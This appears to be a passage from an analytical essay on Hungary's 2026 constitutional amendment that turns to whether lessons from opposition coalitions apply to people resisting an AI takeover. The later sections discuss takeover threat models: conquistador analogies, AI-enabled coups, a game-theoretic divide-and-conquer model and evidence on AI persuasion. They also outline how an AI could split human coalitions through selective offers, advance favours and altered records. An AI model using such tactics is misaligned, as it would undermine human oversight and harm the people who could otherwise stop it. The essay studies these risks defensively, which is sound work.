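In June, parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office and counted past service, which bars Orbán from returning. On 13 July it passed a much larger constitutional amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the session. According to *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (Gizińska, 2026), the amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, removed four Constitutional Court judges by restoring an age limit of 70, and abolished the council's veto over the budget. It also limited members of parliament to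 12 years, again counting past service, so 22 of Fidesz's 52 members cannot run again. Sulyok criticised the amendment but signed it five days later.

The constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski defends President Sulyok's removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She argues that Sulyok had signed illiberal amendments without objection and invoked the rule of law only when his own job was at risk. She adds that the measure is temporary and does not bar him from standing again. The ordinary removal procedure was unlikely to succeed because, as Heitzer (2026) explains in *Ungarn*, it required two-thirds of the Constitutional Court to agree, and Fidesz had chosen the judges.

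Some of the changes reduce the new government's own power. The Constitutional Court can again elect its own president and review tax and budget laws, and judges have more say in choosing the heads of the judiciary. Fewer laws now require a two-thirds majority, so a future government with an ordinary majority could undo more of what Tisza does. The eight-year limit also applies to Magyar. *Hungary's new government should fix what's broken and keep what works* (Bartha) adds that the new president openly criticises the ruling party and has clashed with it over senior appointments. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) also gives a broadly favourable verdict, despite "occasional stumbles".

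Many critics share the government's aims but object to its methods. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Helsinki File* (2026) accepts the removal of some officials but complains that the public had only five days to comment on the draft. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) warned that the plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due process safeguards. According to ConstitutionNet's *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Sulyok's conduct could justify his removal, but the government never properly explained why it chose this method. The amendment also left in place many of Orbán's restrictions on basic rights. A later government with two-thirds of the seats could use the same method to dismiss any official it disliked.

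Fidesz calls the amendment "constitutional revenge". The pro-Fidesz daily Magyar Nemzet, in *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), points out that the limit on parliamentary service affects nobody in Tisza's group. In November Tisza also proposed limiting each party's speeches before the day's agenda to once a week. In a statement published by the Fidesz-friendly news site Origo (*Megszólalt a Fidesz az Országgyűlési korlátozásokról*, 2026), Fidesz described this as building a one-party state. But the same bill would reduce the maximum fines for unruly members, which mainly helps the opposition.

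The limit on parliamentary service is hard to defend as a way of restoring democracy, even though Fidesz, which spent years rewriting the constitution to suit itself, is complaining out of self-interest. The limit will remove many of the most experienced members of the only large opposition party, and Wahman argues that a strong former ruling party helps keep a new government honest.

A coalition might have moved more slowly and achieved less, because a partner could have demanded a longer consultation. Poland's coalition has made only modest progress since 2023, according to Scheppele, but the main obstacles she describes are a hostile president and Constitutional Tribunal, which the coalition lacks the majority to remove. Poland therefore provides little evidence about whether coalition partners restrain one another.

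The government describes its amendment as provisional. *Breaking the Spell* reports that the government has promised to draft a new constitution within 12 to 18 months, with public participation and a referendum. *Breaking the Spell* also asks whether Tisza will change the electoral rules that gave it so much power. Under a proportional system with the same 5 percent threshold, Tisza's share of the list vote would have given it about 109 seats, enough to govern but 24 short of the number needed to change the constitution.

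## Do these lessons apply to people facing an AI that tries to divide them?

Some researchers worry that an advanced AI system could pursue its own aims and take power from people. If governments, companies and citizens could stop it only by acting together, the system might succeed by dividing them rather than overpowering them all. It could offer one government a military advantage and one company higher profits, or spread stories that made each suspect the others. There is no direct evidence about whether an AI system could do this, or whether an alliance would stop it. Research on opposition coalitions can help only by analogy.

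### Who has proposed it

Kokotajlo discussed a similar scenario in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, using the Spanish conquest of Mexico as a precedent. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men. For the final assault on the Aztec capital two years later, he had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took over the whole region. The essay also cites Francisco Pizarro, who entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers during a civil war and allied with some Inca generals, and the Portuguese commander Afonso, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean with local help.

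Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might need only a modest advantage in technology and diplomacy to take power. He imagines people with AI advisers defeating other people, after which the advisers turn out to be the real rulers.

Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. Readers objected that European diseases explain much of what happened in the Americas. He answered that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and fled the capital, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. But Afonso's conquest was also the least ambitious, since he only wanted to hold ports. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo said that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion.

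Other work describes parts of the scenario. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that AI assistants could manipulate their users and take over more and more decisions until they effectively controlled large companies. *AI-enabled coups* describes how a small group, such as military officials or the leaders of an AI project, could use AI to seize power. A reader's comment on it adds that the group would have to trust its AI systems, which would make it easier for an AI to take power for itself.

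Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose influence over society little by little, through existing trends and incentives, even if no AI is hostile. If this is the real danger, a coalition would have no single opponent to unite against. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

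### A model of divided resistance

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, use game theory to study when people threatened by AI should unite. The divider in their model is a human movement, which includes AI companies and opposes restrictions on replacing workers with AI. Two sides fight a series of battles, and a side loses once the other has beaten all its parts. If one side has m equal parts and its opponent has n, that side wins each battle with probability 1 ÷ (1 + sm/n), where s is the opponent's total strength divided by its own. Splitting up makes each part weaker but gives the opponent more parts to beat.

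Their formula gives these chances of overall victory against an opponent that is itself united (n = 1):

| Opponent's relative strength | United movement | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 83% | 90% | 90% |
| Equal | 50% | 43% | 33% |
| Double | 33% | 24% | 17% |

Park and Tegmark prove that, in general, unity is best once the opponent is strong enough. The advantage of splitting up against a weak opponent depends on the assumption that it must fight each part in turn.

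Each member must also decide whether the benefits of unity outweigh the drawbacks. Suppose victory is worth 3 to each member. Against an opponent of double strength, uniting three parts raises the chance of victory by about 17 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 to each. In the model, a larger coalition forms only if all its members agree, so an opponent could prevent it by paying one member slightly more than 0.5 to refuse.

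Venezuela's opposition alliance reduced this danger by letting three-fifths of its members make decisions. The same rule would not help people facing an AI if one of them could keep the system running alone.

Park and Tegmark's main example of disunity is digital artists, some of whom saw AI image generators as a serious threat in 2022 while others preferred to wait. The generators improved greatly within a year. The example illustrates the model but does not test it, since nobody knows whether artists would have kept their incomes if they had united in 2022.

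### How persuasive AI is

An AI that wanted to divide people would have to persuade some of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The discussions typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

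| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | About 13 points |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were bad at noticing the false ones.

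In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations. But a short-lived effect could still matter if it came just before an alliance made a decision.

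The experiments are good evidence that AI can change strangers' opinions in a text conversation. They are much weaker evidence that it could divide an alliance. None of them tested whether an AI could make partners distrust one another. Government negotiators also have colleagues who can check claims, and they have far more at stake than a £1 bonus. Researchers chose what the AI systems would argue for, so the results don't show what aims these systems might have.

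Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how someone might use AI to divide people on a large scale. A swarm is a group of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and a common goal. It could tell each community a different misleading story, making it harder for them to agree. Schroeder and colleagues present this as a possibility, and note that Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, which people ran by hand, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

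### Orbán's AI campaign

Hungary's 2026 election is a less controlled test. Fidesz and its allies used AI-generated videos to argue that a Tisza victory would drag the country into war. One showed a girl waiting for her father, then soldiers capturing and executing him. *Breaking the Spell* states that this AI offensive "failed to persuade", but does not test that claim.

*Why state-sponsored disinformation can fail*, by the Hungarian research institute Political Capital, reports a survey in which 73 percent of social media users had seen manipulative AI-generated political content. Still, 62 percent of the public rejected the claim that Ukraine and Western actors were trying to draw Hungary into the war, while 78 percent of government supporters accepted it. Political Capital concludes that the AI-generated videos mostly reinforced the views of people who already supported Fidesz.

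The AI material did deceive some people. *Hungary's 2026 Election*, by Krekó, Demény and colleagues, reports that 37 percent of those who had seen deepfakes had at some point believed one was real. In the same survey of 1,000 people, 90 percent considered such methods in politics entirely unacceptable. Krekó and colleagues think this disapproval helps explain why the campaign was "only partially successful". But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, so disapproval may offer little protection.

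Orbán's defeat does not prove that the videos had no effect, because Fidesz might have done worse without them. Tech Policy Press's *Orbán's Hungary Defeat Shows Disinformation Is Not a Political Magic Trick* also warns against judging disinformation by who won. Videos from a familiar party are very different from a private conversation with a system that can answer objections. Tisza also ran alone, so the campaign could not show whether AI can divide allied parties.

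### What could carry over

People facing an AI would have the same commitment problem as opposition parties. Two governments that agreed to shut down a powerful system would each have to trust the other not to keep a copy. The AI could divide partners with selective offers, as regimes do with cabinet posts, because an offer to one partner gives the others reason to doubt that partner.

An AI would have a commitment problem too. In the earlier bargaining example, party B had to be at least 67 percent sure of its partner to turn down a government favour worth 1. If B thought an AI had only an even chance of keeping its promise, the same favour would be worth 0.5, and B would need to be only 33 percent sure of its partner. An authoritarian government has some reason to keep its promises, since it may need new partners at the next election. An AI that had taken power permanently would not have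 that reason. Cortés's allies learned too late that his treaties were worth little. But an AI could avoid the problem by delivering the favour in advance, for example by handing over a useful technology.

Like a parallel vote count, an independent record of what an AI system had done and what it had offered to whom could help by giving people who distrust one another the same facts. This matters more if people cannot recognise false claims for themselves, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Venezuela's opposition had printed tally sheets that the government could not alter, but an AI might be able to change a computer record. Venezuela's experience also showed that proof is not enough if nobody with power acts on it.

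The case for uniting early may be stronger against an AI than against a government. Opposition parties often wait to unite until the government looks weak, and some still win. If an AI system were steadily becoming more capable, waiting would make it harder to stop. Van de Walle's tipping game could also work in the AI's favor. Each company or government that sided with the AI would make it look more likely to win, which would give the next one a reason to follow.

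### What probably would not

Opposition leaders must agree by election day or face the voters divided. People facing an AI might never have such a deadline, and each month it could seem reasonable to wait for more evidence. Governments could set a deadline themselves, but they could also postpone it.

Opposition parties can add up their votes to see whether uniting should be enough to win. People facing an AI would have no such count, and the size of their coalition would matter less than whether it included the few members who could stop the AI. An alliance of most of the world's governments might fail because one country outside it kept the AI running, while a single company might succeed if it controlled the only computers the AI could use.

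Even a government that cheats usually needs some people to vote for it, and many more to work for it. *AI-enabled coups* points out that dictators still depend on soldiers and civil servants. An AI that could do their work would not need their obedience. But as long as it needed people to supply electricity or repair machines, those people would keep some of the power that Serbia's striking miners had in 2000.

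The most serious difference may be that an AI would have fewer human supporters who could defect. Chile's commanders refused to help Pinochet overturn the result, and former ministers helped defeat the governments of Kenya and Malaysia. An AI's human helpers might change sides in the same way, but it is unclear whether its software agents would. People might be able to exploit conflicts between AI systems with different aims. Kokotajlo doubts that such conflicts would save people, because the conquistadors won while fighting one another and he expects AIs to be good at coordinating.

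Opposition parties can often try again after a defeat. Kenya's lost twice before winning in 2002. If an AI took permanent control, people would have no later election in which to use what they had learned.

### How far to trust the analogy

The analogy is most useful for the period when an AI still needs people. It would have to influence governments and companies that had their own rivalries. The history of coalitions suggests looking at which partner has the most to gain from a separate deal, whether anyone can enforce the agreement, and who can check the facts.

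The comparison with opposition coalitions could mislead people into thinking that a broad alliance is enough, or that they can wait for the other side to make a mistake. It could also lead them to take an ordinary disagreement for a deliberate attempt to divide them, when governments and companies have many reasons of their own to quarrel. The coalition statistics cannot settle any of this because they don't measure the odds against an AI.

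Researchers could test part of the scenario directly by asking groups of people to negotiate an agreement that would benefit them all, and randomly assigning some groups an AI system instructed to divide them through private messages. Comparing the AI with a human given the same task would show whether the persuasive advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues found extends to dividing partners. The stakes would still be lower than in the scenario, because participants would know they could go home afterwards.
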